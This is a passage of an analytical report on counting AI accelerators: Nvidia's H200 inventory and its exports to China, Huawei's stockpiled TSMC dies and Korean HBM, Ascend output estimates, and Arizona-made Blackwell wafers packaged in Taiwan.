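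Late sales also distort estimates of when components were made. Epoch treats the sold and unsold MI308Xs as one batch, built mostly in early 2025, and excludes the fourth-quarter sales from its normal calculation. Applying its usual ten-week lag to those sales would have dated most of the dies to the third quarter of 2025, at least two quarters too late.

### The H200s that Nvidia kept at full cost

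Nvidia had less reason to take a loss on the H200 than on the H20, because the H200 is much more capable and Nvidia could sell it in most other countries. Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in inventory at the end of 2025. The US barred exports of the chip to China for nearly all of that year. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers.

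Epoch valued the H200s at a manufacturing cost of $3,480 each, or $2.45 billion in total. It subtracted that amount from Nvidia's finished goods before converting the remainder into Blackwells. Without the subtraction, the estimate would have included about 330,000 Blackwells that Nvidia never made, at an average cost of $7,450 each (assuming three B300s for every B200 and the costs given earlier).

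Epoch dates 15% of the H200s to the first quarter of 2025, 22% to the second, 45% to the third and 18% to the fourth. It reasons that Nvidia would not hold strong products for long, but that Blackwell had taken over most of the supply by the end of the year. It calls this spread highly uncertain.

The third-quarter share, 315,000 chips, is the hardest to believe. VectorShift's summary puts total Hopper revenue at about $2 billion for the quarter to October 2025, which would be 80,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. Nvidia would then have added about four H200s to its stock for every one it sold, at a time when it could not legally ship them to China. It may have been betting on a change of policy, or using up memory and packaging it had already committed to buy. Epoch mentions supply commitments as a possible reason. If Nvidia did not build up stock this way, many of the chips must have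 been older than Epoch assumes, and their parts came from the months when packaging was tightest.

### The route through the United States

The US Commerce Department formally changed its policy in January 2026, from a presumption that it would refuse H200 licenses to a review of each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

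- Exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- Chinese buyers must follow compliance and screening procedures.
- A third party must test the chips in the United States.

A 25% tariff also applies to eligible chips that enter the United States on their way to China. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore crosses the Pacific twice before it reaches a Chinese buyer.

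Import counts that ignore re-exports would overstate American holdings, because these chips enter the United States for testing and then leave again.

The tariff can also inflate a chip count estimated from inventory value. On a chip valued at $25,000, it would come to $6,250, which is more than the chip cost to make. Companies normally include import duties in the cost of inventory, so Nvidia could record a tested but unsold H200 at about $9,700. At that value, 600,000 chips would be worth $5.8 billion, and dividing by Epoch's production cost estimate of $3,480 would give 1.7 million chips. The calculation assumes that Nvidia paid the tariff itself and on the full price, neither of which is publicly known.

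The volume limit is less restrictive than it sounds. If officials count it chip for chip, Nvidia could export all 700,000 H200s once it had shipped 1.4 million to American customers. By November 2026, Washington had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips. Ten such allowances would total a million chips, more than Nvidia had in stock.

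### What had reached China by November 2026

Beijing's restrictions turned out to be tighter than Washington's. In July 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese officials had told several companies they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training AI models. Total approvals might be under 200,000, and officials wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for running models. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August under import licenses that China granted case by case. James reported that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

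In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's shipments of Hopper data-center products to China were less than 1% of its $89.0 billion of data-center revenue, or under $890 million. They rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. That was 2.2% of Nvidia's reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion.

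On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive and finance chief, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia left these sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, but it had also assumed no data-center compute revenue from China in its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion. Her statement is therefore better evidence of a halt than the forecast.

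If the $2.4 billion came entirely from H200s at $25,000 each, it would represent 96,000 chips, and the previous quarter would add at most 36,000. Financial Express warns against treating the figure as H200 revenue alone, because Nvidia did not break it down. The $25,000 price is also uncertain. Some of the chips may have gone to Chinese companies' facilities abroad or still been in Hong Kong when Nvidia recorded the sale.

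Reports from inside China suggest a similar scale. In CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, another Reuters story, a person familiar with the matter said several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Three people said small quantities had also entered through intermediaries and indirect routes. Tens of thousands of chips is therefore a reasonable estimate for direct deliveries to the mainland, and more than 150,000 looks unlikely.

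Prices support a low estimate of how many H200s have entered mainland China. By the end of October 2026, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Prices could hardly have tripled if several hundred thousand chips had arrived.

### Counting the chips in Hong Kong

CNA attributes the figure of 600,000 stored H200s to two people familiar with the matter. Nvidia did not comment. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a compatible account from Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept delivery.

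The 600,000 chips are 100,000 fewer than the 700,000 that Nvidia held at the end of 2025, and the difference is close to the number that the Chinese sales imply. The match may be a coincidence, because Nvidia could have made more H200s in 2026 or sold some elsewhere, and other warehouses may hold more.

It is also unclear who owned the chips. At $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would bring in $15 billion, but Nvidia's Hopper sales to China in the two quarters to October were at most $3.3 billion, so Nvidia cannot have recorded most of the chips as sales to China. If Nvidia still owned them in July, they would have made up $2.1 billion of its $7.0 billion of finished goods when valued at manufacturing cost, which is plausible. Including the full tariff would raise that to $5.8 billion, leaving very little for Blackwells and graphics cards. So either Nvidia's books did not include the full tariff,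 many of the chips reached Hong Kong after July, or someone else owned them.

Hong Kong is part of China but a separate customs territory, so the number of accelerators physically in China depends on whether Hong Kong is included. A count that includes it would contain all 600,000 chips, while a mainland count would contain only those that Beijing had let in, plus any that came through indirect routes. The difference is several times larger than the direct deliveries, so anyone estimating Chinese holdings has to say which territory the estimate covers.

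Neither count describes China's usable computing power well, because the stored chips are not running and Nvidia, if it still owns them, could send them to another country. They are best listed separately as finished stock with no settled destination. Any unsold H20s belong in the same category, because they add to no country's computing power even if they are in a Taiwanese or American warehouse. If Beijing approved large imports, mainland holdings could rise by hundreds of thousands of chips in a few weeks, with no change in that year's wafer starts, memory output or packaging.

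Chinese companies could also have installed their H200s in data centers abroad, where James reported most of the allowance had to stay. Those chips would count toward the host country's holdings, whoever owned them. That option narrowed on November 16, 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia's chips remotely through overseas data centers. Nvidia announced a day later that it had stopped shipping.

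## Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies and foreign memory

The export controls that stranded Nvidia's chips also gave Chinese companies a reason to stockpile parts. The best-documented case is Huawei, which designs the Ascend accelerators. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025. Most of the processor dies in those chips came from TSMC, and almost all the HBM came from South Korea. Huawei had probably obtained most of both by the end of 2024. Counting only what Chinese factories produced in those two years would miss most of the accelerators.

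### Dies ordered through an intermediary

In 2020 the US government tightened its trade restrictions on Huawei, cutting it off from TSMC. That left Huawei dependent on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which could make 7-nanometer chips but threw away most of the large ones. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Huawei used shell companies to order Ascend dies from TSMC, which shipped them to China.

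*Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei in October 2024. The orders came to light when TechInsights found a TSMC die in a Huawei product. TSMC stopped shipping to one Chinese customer that October while it investigated, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2025 the US government introduced the Foundry Rule, which allows foundries to make advanced chips only for approved designers and should make it much harder for Huawei to buy through another company again.

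Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis put the number above 2.9 million. Lennart Heim, an analyst who studies AI chip supply, estimated about 3 million, according to a Tom's Hardware article that 3DTested reprinted. The estimates don't conflict, because "more than 2 million" is a lower limit.

The higher figure is barely compatible with a $500 million purchase. CSIS estimates that a wafer has room for about 80 Ascend dies of 666 square millimeters each. Assuming TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, Huawei bought 50,000 wafers with room for 4 million dies, and 72% of them had to work to reach the higher figure. CSIS puts Nvidia's defect-free yield on the same generation of TSMC process at 41.5% in 2020. A yield of 72% is possible because TSMC had four years to improve and Huawei could also use dies with some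 circuits switched off. A yield of only 50% would be enough to produce the 2 million dies that CSIS reports.

### Memory bought before the December 2024 controls

Most Chinese companies could still buy HBM legally until the end of 2024. Bloomberg reported in August that Washington planned to restrict sales of advanced HBM to all of China, which gave buyers about four months' notice. The US Commerce Department announced the controls on December 2 and required full compliance on December 31.

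*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that Samsung sold HBM to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei. It counts 11.4 million stacks from Samsung, 7 million of them sold in the month between the announcement of the export controls and the compliance date. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Samsung had plenty to sell because it had failed to win Western accelerator makers as customers.

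HBM takes more than six months to make, so Samsung must already have had those 7 million stacks in storage or close to completion at the time of the announcement. At 16 gigabytes each and an assumed $10 a gigabyte, they were worth about $1.1 billion. Epoch AI's component estimates imply world HBM sales of about $18 billion in 2024, or $1.5 billion a month, so Samsung would have sold China about three quarters of a normal month's world sales. That is believable only if Samsung was clearing out a large stock of older memory.

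| Stock | Estimate | Who made it | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC dies | More than 2 million | CSIS | Government officials |
| TSMC dies | More than 2.9 million | SemiAnalysis | Its own research |
| TSMC dies | About 3 million | Lennart Heim | His own estimate |
| HBM | 13 million stacks, 11.4 million from Samsung | SemiAnalysis | Its own research |
| HBM | At least a year's production | CSIS | Industry sources |

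The two HBM estimates are roughly compatible, since Huawei's 2025 production would have needed 6 to 8 million stacks. Epoch AI also uses the 13 million total, but probably took it from SemiAnalysis rather than estimating it independently.

Any limit with a gap between announcement and enforcement invites stockpiling like this, which is also a problem for international agreements on AI chips.

### Teardowns and company replies

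The best physical evidence came in October 2025, when TechInsights concluded from a teardown of several 910Cs, then Huawei's leading accelerator, that TSMC had made the processor dies. It also found an older generation of HBM and named Samsung and SK Hynix among the component suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Patel, Nishball and Xie had written in April that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both 910Bs and 910Cs and found TSMC dies in every one.

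In March 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* accepted that Huawei had deceived TSMC but argued that the 910C had a single processor die, which SMIC made, and had "nothing to do with TSMC". The teardown contradicts the TSMC claim. Later estimates from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI agree with CSIS that each 910C has two dies.

A teardown proves where the parts in a few samples came from, but not how many dies or memory stacks Huawei had or whether other 910Cs contained SMIC dies.

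Huawei did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment on the CSIS claims. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information in 2026 that they comply with export rules, and that SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. Both companies' statements could be true even though their memory is in Ascends, because other companies could have bought the memory and passed it on to Huawei.

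### Dies and stacks used in 2024 and 2025

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which is exactly one die per 910B and two per 910C. They also wrote that 13 million memory stacks would supply 1.6 million 910Cs, or about eight stacks each. Epoch AI's figures also give eight, since a 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory in 16-gigabyte stacks. A 910B has 64 gigabytes, or four stacks.

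SemiAnalysis said only that most of the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024 were 910Bs. The lower figures in the table assume that all were 910Bs, and the higher figures assume that half were 910Cs. For 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast 653,000 910Cs, and the table counts the other 152,000 chips as 910Bs. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. The last two rows apply that rate to both models and assume that nothing in a failed package can be recovered.

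| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascends shipped | 507,000 | 805,000 | 1,312,000 |
| Dies in those chips (million) | 0.5–0.8 | 1.5 | 2.0–2.2 |
| HBM stacks in those chips (million) | 2.0–3.0 | 5.8 | 7.9–8.9 |
| Dies used, including packaging losses (million) | 0.7–1.0 | 1.9 | 2.6–3.0 |
| HBM stacks used, including packaging losses (million) | 2.7–4.1 | 7.8 | 10.5–11.8 |

Huawei would therefore have used 2.6 to 3.0 million dies by the end of 2025, about as many as the 2.9 million that SemiAnalysis says Huawei got from TSMC. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, by early June 2026. At the 2025 rate of use, and with no other dies, the stockpile would have run out between late December 2025 and late February 2026. To keep up that rate until June, Huawei would have needed another 0.5 to 0.9 million dies from SMIC.

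That was well within SMIC's capacity. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. If so, Huawei ended the year with more than 2 million unused dies from SMIC and TSMC combined. Its stockpile would hardly have shrunk during the year, and losing access to TSMC would no longer have limited production.

Patel and colleagues' forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 needs more adjustment. Shipped chips contain only 7.9 to 8.9 million of the original 13 million stacks. The remaining 4 to 5 million would be enough for at least 500,000 more 910Cs.

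Packaging losses and other buyers can explain the difference. Failed packages would have wasted 2.6 to 3.0 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, which leaves 2.6 million for other Chinese chip companies. Together these slightly exceed the missing 4 to 5 million. Chips still in packaging at the end of the year would have used another 0.9 million stacks, assuming two months of 910C production at the 2025 rate, or about 110,000 chips. On these assumptions, the memory would have run out a little before the end of 2025 unless smuggled HBM added to it or packaging yields were better than 75%.

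Epoch AI did a similar calculation in its 2026 study of Huawei and found 2.8 million memory stacks left, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. It started from 10.4 million stacks and subtracted the 7.6 million needed for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs at a packaging yield of 80%.

The two results differ mostly because they cover different periods. Epoch AI subtracted only production from late 2024 onward, because it treats the 13 million stacks as purchases from the last few months of 2024. Patel and colleagues describe the 13 million as all the stacks China had procured. If they are right, Huawei had already used some of the stacks in chips it made earlier in 2024.

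The number of 910Cs Huawei made in 2025 matters even more. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's estimate of 653,000. At the lower number, Huawei would have used 3.8 million fewer HBM stacks, and the remaining stacks would have supplied 220,000 to 350,000 910Cs in 2026. SemiAnalysis's date for when the HBM runs out therefore depends on its high estimate of 910C output.

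Comparing die supply with shipments can't show which estimate of the number of TSMC dies is right, because even the lower CSIS figure of 2 million fits the shipments if SMIC supplied another 0.6 to 1.0 million dies by the end of 2025.

### SMIC's output as a guide to Ascend production

In early 2025, CSIS estimated that SMIC could process 20,000 7-nanometer wafers a month. A source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 Ascend dies on each wafer were fully functional, a yield of 20%. Based on SMIC's capacity alone, Ascend production would have been about 320,000 good dies a month if SMIC had used all of those wafers for Ascend.

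SMIC also made Huawei's phone processors, which are smaller and easier to produce, and SemiAnalysis thought Ascend got a fairly low share of capacity. Assuming a 10% share, SMIC would have made 32,000 Ascend dies a month. Its Ascend ramp began only in the third quarter of 2024, so it would have made about 190,000 dies that year. After packaging losses, that would have been enough for about 144,000 910Bs, compared with the 507,000 Ascends that Huawei shipped. The same method gives about 160,000 Ascends for 2025, a fifth of SemiAnalysis's figure.

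The analyst could raise the 2025 estimate to 805,000 by assuming that SMIC gave half its capacity to Ascend. Doubling the yield would have almost the same effect as doubling the share. The Financial Times reported a yield of about 40% in February 2025, but CSIS's sources rejected that figure and said the yield was still 20%. CSIS suggested that the higher number might include dies that work with reduced performance. Because the yield and the share were both so uncertain, an analyst could have matched a capacity estimate to almost any level of shipments, and might easily have concluded that SMIC was doing much better than it was.

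By late 2025, an estimate based on die production would have overstated Huawei's accelerator output. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could build as many as 1.2 million 910B dies in the fourth quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. That is enough for 600,000 910C packages, which would also have needed 4.8 million HBM stacks, almost half of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei had bought before the export controls. The dies would have had to wait for memory, much as H100 dies had waited for packaging in 2023. SemiAnalysis estimated that with enough memory for all its dies, Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, 46% more than it was expected to ship.

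### What happened in 2026

SemiAnalysis forecast that China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 if no more foreign HBM reached the country. It expected CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM memory, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Huawei's output would have fallen by almost two thirds.

Output rose instead. The research firm IDC estimated that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, which cites a Reuters report. That is about twice the forecast for the whole year. If Huawei shipped as many in the second half, the year's total would be about 1.14 million, 42% above SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025. IDC and SemiAnalysis may count chips differently, but the difference is unlikely to be large enough to hide a fall of two thirds.

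Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is higher, at 1.5 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory available for each model. The Ascend 950, Huawei's newest generation, comes in two versions, the 950PR for reading users' requests and the 950DT for training models and generating answers.

| Chip | Source of memory | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 |
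|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Memory other than HBM, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, stretched by memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips use no HBM. Huawei paired the 950PR with slower memory, probably similar to the LPDDR used in phones, which CXMT was already making in quantity. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but bandwidth matters less when a model is reading a request than when it is generating the answer. SemiAnalysis had mentioned slower memory as an option but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. An estimate of Huawei's 2026 output based on its HBM supply would therefore have missed about 750,000 accelerators.

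Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make about 750,000 chips with HBM in 2026, slightly fewer than the 805,000 it was expected to ship in 2025. Production of the 910C would fall by about a third from SemiAnalysis's 2025 figure. So memory limited Huawei roughly as SemiAnalysis had predicted. The forecast of total output was wrong because Huawei changed the design and could still get some foreign HBM, from the stockpile or from smugglers. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

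The number of Huawei chips rises by 86% from 2025 to 2026, but their total computing power rises by only 53% if a 910B is worth half a 910C. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak arithmetic speed with that of Nvidia's H100. A 910C is worth about 0.79 H100-equivalents and a 950 only about 0.5, because Huawei made the newer chip's dies smaller to improve their yield. With the same assumption about the 910B, the total is about 575,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 shipments and 880,000 for 2026.

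Some of the 2026 numbers may be too high. Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year* in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, which casts doubt on the 240,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expected to use domestic HBM. Huawei was still testing its large 950DT systems in early December and expected to supply them in volume around the end of the year, according to *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, 2026). Without any 950DTs, Epoch AI's estimate would fall to 1.18 million chips, still well above the 2025 total.

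Huawei describes the memory in both versions of the 950 as its own HBM technology but has not said who makes it. Epoch AI inferred that the 950PR does not use HBM, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM. The HBM shortage in China supports that inference. If the 950PR did use HBM, 750,000 units would need 96 million gigabytes, equivalent to 6 million of the old Samsung stacks, and China makes almost no HBM.

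The remaining Samsung stacks can't relieve the HBM shortage for Huawei's newest chips. They hold 16 gigabytes each and are too slow for the 950DT, whose smaller version needs four faster stacks of 24 gigabytes. Huawei can use up the Samsung stacks only by continuing to make the 910C.

Prices suggest that the shortage got worse during 2026. A chip broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of a stack of HBM3E, a newer type of high-bandwidth memory, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year, and Huawei had asked some customers to find their own memory, as Stan reported. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters story from September, put the price of a 910C board at more than 110,000 yuan, up from about 90,000 at the start of the year. The price of the 950PR rose from roughly 60,000 to more than 80,000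 yuan. That is a larger percentage increase than the 910C's, though the 950PR probably contains no HBM, so strong demand must explain part of it.

聯合新聞網 reported that some customers who had placed Ascend orders in the previous two months would receive them in the second half of 2027, a wait of about a year. It linked the rush of orders to the new US export rules in November, so the wait also partly reflects demand.

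The same article gives a rare figure for Ascends in use. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company had deployed more than 1,000 large 910C systems over the previous year or so. If each was a CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the chips, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. That is a minimum for China's holdings, because Huawei also sells the 910C in smaller servers, but it is too low to show whether the high or the low estimate of 2025 production is correct.

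## US-made Blackwell wafers that are packaged in Taiwan

TSMC makes some Blackwell dies in Arizona, but no US plant can yet package them in volume, so they go to Taiwan to be made into accelerators. Huawei similarly built accelerators in China around dies that TSMC had made in Taiwan.

On October 17, 2025, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang visited TSMC's Phoenix fab to celebrate the first Blackwell wafer made in the United States. Nvidia's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* said the event showed that Blackwell had reached volume production there, and did not mention packaging. The first wafer may have been finished months earlier. Nvidia had announced in April 2025 that Blackwell production had started in Phoenix, and wafers started then would have come out between late June and mid-August, given 10 to 17 weeks in the fab.

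### Where the parts are and who owns them

TSMC owns a wafer while it is in the Phoenix fab. A count of US factory output would include the wafer when it leaves the line, but a count of Taiwanese factory output would not include it, even though TSMC's consolidated accounts do.

The wafer then flies to Taiwan. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's First Arizona-Made Blackwell Wafer Exposes a Hidden Weakness*, thought it would probably travel whole and that TSMC would cut it there. During the flight, the wafer is Nvidia's work in process if ownership passes in Arizona, and still TSMC's if it passes later. Ownership doesn't determine where the dies are, so an estimate based on Nvidia's inventory can include dies in Arizona, in Taiwan or in the air.

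Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and TSMC produce the first Blackwell wafer made in the U.S.* reports that TSMC packages the B300 at a plant in Taiwan with CoWoS-L, the CoWoS variant that Blackwell uses. HBM stacks from SK Hynix and Samsung would appear in a Korean count as memory output and then as exports. Micron is American but has made most of its HBM in Asia, so most of its stacks would also be missing from a count of US production.

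Nvidia owns the finished accelerator, which is in Taiwan. A server maker there may build it into a server, or Nvidia may ship it to Texas, where the company planned server plants with Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Dallas. In April 2025, Nvidia expected both plants to ramp up within 12 to 15 months. An Arizona die that ends up in a Texas server crosses the Pacific twice, a detour comparable to the one H200s bound for China make for US inspection.

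| Step | Location | Usual owner | A US count records | A Taiwanese count records | A Korean count records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Arizona | TSMC | A wafer, once finished | Nothing | Nothing |
| Flight | Between the two | TSMC or Nvidia | A wafer exported | A wafer imported, on arrival | Nothing |
| Test and dicing | Taiwan | Nvidia | Nothing | Dies | Nothing |
| Delivery of Korean HBM | Korea, then Taiwan | Memory maker, then Nvidia | Nothing | HBM stacks imported | HBM stacks made and exported |
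| Packaging and final test | Taiwan | Nvidia | Nothing | A package | Nothing |
| Server assembly in Texas | United States | Server maker | A package imported, then a server | A package exported | Nothing |
| Server assembly in Taiwan | Taiwan | Server maker | Nothing | A server | Nothing |
| Installation | Buyer's country | Buyer | A server, if the site is American | A server, if the site is Taiwanese | A server, if the site is Korean |

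Suppose, with invented numbers, that Arizona ships 2,500 Blackwell wafers in a month and each yields 20 accelerators. TSMC packages all 50,000 accelerators in Taiwan, then ships 30,000 to data centers in the United States and 20,000 to data centers in Japan. Counting all the US wafer output as an addition to US holdings gives 50,000 accelerators, two thirds too many. Adding that output to US imports gives 80,000, because the dies in the 30,000 imported accelerators are counted twice. The 20,000 accelerators in Japan belong in Japanese holdings, even though their wafers were made in the United States and even if an American company owns them.

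A wafer announced as "Blackwell" may also be for a workstation or gaming chip rather than the B300. I-Connect007's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Made in Arizona Still Head to Taiwan* (2025) notes that the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation chip, and most of Nvidia's gaming chips do not need CoWoS, so companies could make them entirely in the United States.

### How many wafers Arizona makes

Nvidia and TSMC gave no wafer count at the October event. David Keller, head of TSMC North America, said there that the Arizona line would produce thousands of Blackwell chips, according to AZ Big Media's *TSMC Arizona celebrates Blackwell production with NVIDIA CEO*. A wafer yields perhaps 30 to 50 working dies, so a hundred or so wafers would be enough.

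The only capacity figures come from the trade press. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites* put the fab's initial output at 10,000 wafers a month, with 20,000 planned at full capacity, and listed Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm as customers. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, described the fab in July 2026 as profitable and still ramping up, so its output was probably between the two figures.

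If Nvidia received a quarter of the lower figure, it would get 2,500 wafers a month, enough for 37,500 to 62,500 accelerators at 15 to 25 per wafer. The quarter share is a guess based on the number of customers. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia used about 23,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025, so Arizona would supply roughly a tenth of that. Epoch AI's world total already counts Arizona's wafers, because TSMC's revenue includes them.

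### What the flight adds to the lag

If a wafer left the Phoenix fab on the day of the ceremony, TSMC would have finished the accelerators made from it between mid-December 2025 and the end of January 2026. This estimate uses the usual 7 to 14 weeks from wafer test to final test and assumes one week for transport and customs clearance. Some wafers made in the United States in 2025 therefore became accelerators only in 2026.

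The flights add little to the lag. If each crossing takes a week, the two crossings on the Texas route raise the central estimate for a B300 from 23 weeks to 25, not counting server assembly. At the 2025 growth rate of CoWoS capacity, counting wafer starts as finished accelerators then overstates the number finished by about 29% instead of 26%. By Little's law, if 2,500 wafers ship each month and each spends a week in transit, about 580 are on the way at any time, enough for some 12,000 accelerators.

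Waiting for a packaging slot could take much longer. When packaging is short, as Wei said it was in July 2026, TSMC could store the finished wafers in Phoenix or in Taiwan. Its choice would determine which country's inventory includes the die bank, but not when the accelerators are ready. An inspector counting stocks in Taiwan would miss any wafers kept in Phoenix.

### What customs records can show

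Customs statistics record the tariff code, quantity, value, month and partner country of goods that cross a border. They contain no sign of dicing and packaging in Taiwan until the product is exported, and the published totals do not show who owns the goods or which company designed them.

The tariff codes are broad. Most customs authorities use the Harmonized System, whose six-digit codes are the same everywhere. Code 8542.31 covers integrated circuits that are "processors and controllers", whether or not they are combined with memory. That includes phone and PC processors, the small controllers in cars and household appliances, Blackwell dies, and finished accelerators with their memory. The system's official notes place uncut wafers and loose chips under the same heading as packaged circuits, so an Arizona wafer could fly to Taiwan under 8542.31 and return as 20 accelerators under the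 same code. Countries add their own digits for finer categories, but those don't match across borders, and a separate line for graphics processors would still group gaming chips with accelerators.

Declared quantities are no more reliable. One wafer holds the dies for 15 to 25 accelerators, so a shipment declared as one wafer contains about as much as one declared as 50 dies. Once a server maker has mounted the accelerators, they ship under the codes for computers, where one item may contain eight accelerators or none.

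Trade values help more, because an accelerator is worth much more than its dies. At the $17,500 that Epoch AI assumes for a 5-nanometer wafer, 2,500 wafers would add about $44 million a month to US exports to Taiwan. If Nvidia declared the resulting 50,000 accelerators at the price of a B200, they would be worth nearly $1.9 billion, more than 40 times as much. A large rise in the value of Taiwanese shipments to the United States is therefore fair evidence of more accelerators, though price changes and other processors can also cause one. A rise in US chip exports to Taiwan is much weaker evidence, because Apple's and Qualcomm's Arizona wafers may also be sent there.

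The recorded country of origin can also mislead. US customs has generally assigned a chip to the country where it was packaged, so a B300 with Arizona dies would enter the United States as a Taiwanese product, and the import figures would not link it to the wafer that left Phoenix three months earlier.

The same problem affects HBM, which shares its six-digit code, 8542.32, with ordinary memory and flash storage. Korean exports to Taiwan under that code therefore set only a loose upper limit on the HBM that arrived directly from Korea.

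### Packaging plants in the United States

The chip packager Amkor has the most advanced plan for packaging accelerators in the United States, a campus it is building in Peoria, near Phoenix. Arizona Commerce Authority's *Amkor Technology Breaks Ground on New Semiconductor Advanced Packaging and Test Campus* (2025) gives mid-2027 for completion of the first building and early 2028 for the start of production, and lists Apple and Nvidia as customers. MarketBeat's *Amkor Technology Details $7B Arizona Expansion, Advanced Packaging Push Under New CEO* reported in March 2026 that this schedule still held and that Amkor had sized the first phase for roughly 25,000 wafers a month.

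Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia used about 1.3 CoWoS wafers for every logic wafer in 2025. If all 25,000 of Amkor's monthly wafers were similar, its plant could package the dies from about 19,000 logic wafers a month, almost the full planned output of TSMC's first Arizona fab. It will probably package fewer accelerator dies than that, because Apple's chips will take some of the space and a new plant needs time to ramp up. In September 2026 Amkor said that customer commitments had already exceeded the first phase's 33,000 square meters of clean room. It announced a second phase of 60,000 square meters, to be built from late 2027 to the end of 2029. If equipment takes as long to install as in the first phase, the second will start production in the second half of 2030.

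Nvidia is helping to pay for the expansion under a $1.5 billion agreement, announced by Amkor in July 2026, in which it prepays for Arizona capacity. A month earlier, TSMC and Amkor had signed a 10-year agreement for TSMC to buy packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona. Their announcement does not name a packaging technology, but The Tribune's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in US* links the deal to a 2024 memorandum that included CoWoS. It is still unclear whether Amkor will offer CoWoS-L, the variant Blackwell needs, from the first day.

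TSMC also plans its own packaging in Phoenix. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) lists ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research center. According to PeopleNews' *川普盛讚魏哲家「大人物」 台積電2650億美元布局曝最新進度*, early construction of the first packaging plant began at the start of 2026. The article gives no opening date.

| Plant | State in late 2026 | Expected production |
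|---|---|---|
| Amkor Arizona, phase 1 | Under construction | Early 2028 |
| Amkor Arizona, phase 2 | Construction to begin in late 2027 | About the second half of 2030 (inferred) |
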